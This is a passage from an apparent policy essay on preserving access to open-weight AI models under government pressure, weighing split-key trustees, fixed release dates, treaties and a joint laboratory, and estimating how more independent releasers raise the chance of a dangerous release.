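10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

With a single trustee, the arrangement would fail 20% of the time. Dividing the key also prevents any one trustee from publishing the model early or selling it. These invented numbers are too optimistic if the governments cooperate, since they could agree to block all five trustees.

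The condition for release is harder to design than the encryption. If the condition were "the president has seized power," the trustees might disagree about whether it had been met, and the president's lawyers might be threatening them at the time. A date is much harder to dispute, so a company could agree that every model becomes public 18 months after it finishes training unless a majority of trustees finds a specific danger. The company's government could still forbid it to deposit later models, and sending even an encrypted model abroad might require an export licence.

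A trustee can also release only models that already exist. If a company's private model is eight months ahead of its published one, releasing it gives the public a one-time gain of eight months. After that, the weights become outdated like any others, and replacing them requires someone who still has the money and chips to train a successor.

**A treaty** could commit countries to keep releasing models or to leave one another's releases alone. Any member could still stop or block releases by leaving the treaty or claiming a national security exception. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, six months after giving notice. Countries might do better to build a joint laboratory, as European states did for particle physics with CERN, and put its data centres and staff in several countries. Then no single government could close it, though the one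 hosting the largest data centre could do great damage. Negotiations would take years, and recent talks between the United States and China have been about guardrails and human control, not guaranteeing releases.

The hardest of these arrangements to block would combine a fixed publication date, encrypted copies already in many countries and a split decryption key. But a developer has to agree to this while it can still refuse, and the companies with the best models would lose the most by agreeing.

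### More releasers, more dangerous models

Every new releaser is another organisation that might publish something it shouldn't. A dangerous model needs only one careless developer, whatever the others decide. If each of n releasers has an independent chance q of publishing a model that causes a disaster, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each releaser independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 27% with three releasers and 57% with eight. Independent releasers protect the supply of open models from a halt, but they also make it harder for anyone to stop a bad release. Both effects are strongest with distributed training. Epoch AI points out that it limits what governments can regulate by monitoring large data centres. A project without a head office also has nobody whom officials could ask to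 wait for a safety test.

Some releasers are more dangerous than others, but the formula treats them all the same. Olmo 3 gives a criminal almost nothing beyond what Kimi K3.1 Pro already offers, so a reserve of weaker releasers adds little danger while stronger ones are active. Some releasers are also more careful than others. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36% on a test of refusing requests about weapons and violence, although people with the weights can remove either model's safeguards.

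This reassurance no longer applies after a halt, because the substitutes would then be trying to publish the strongest open models in the world. If governments had stopped the main releasers because of a real danger, such as a model that could help make a biological weapon, a substitute that restored the check would also restore the danger. It could leave the biological knowledge out of its model, but it could less easily leave out the hacking ability, which an election authority needs to defend itself.
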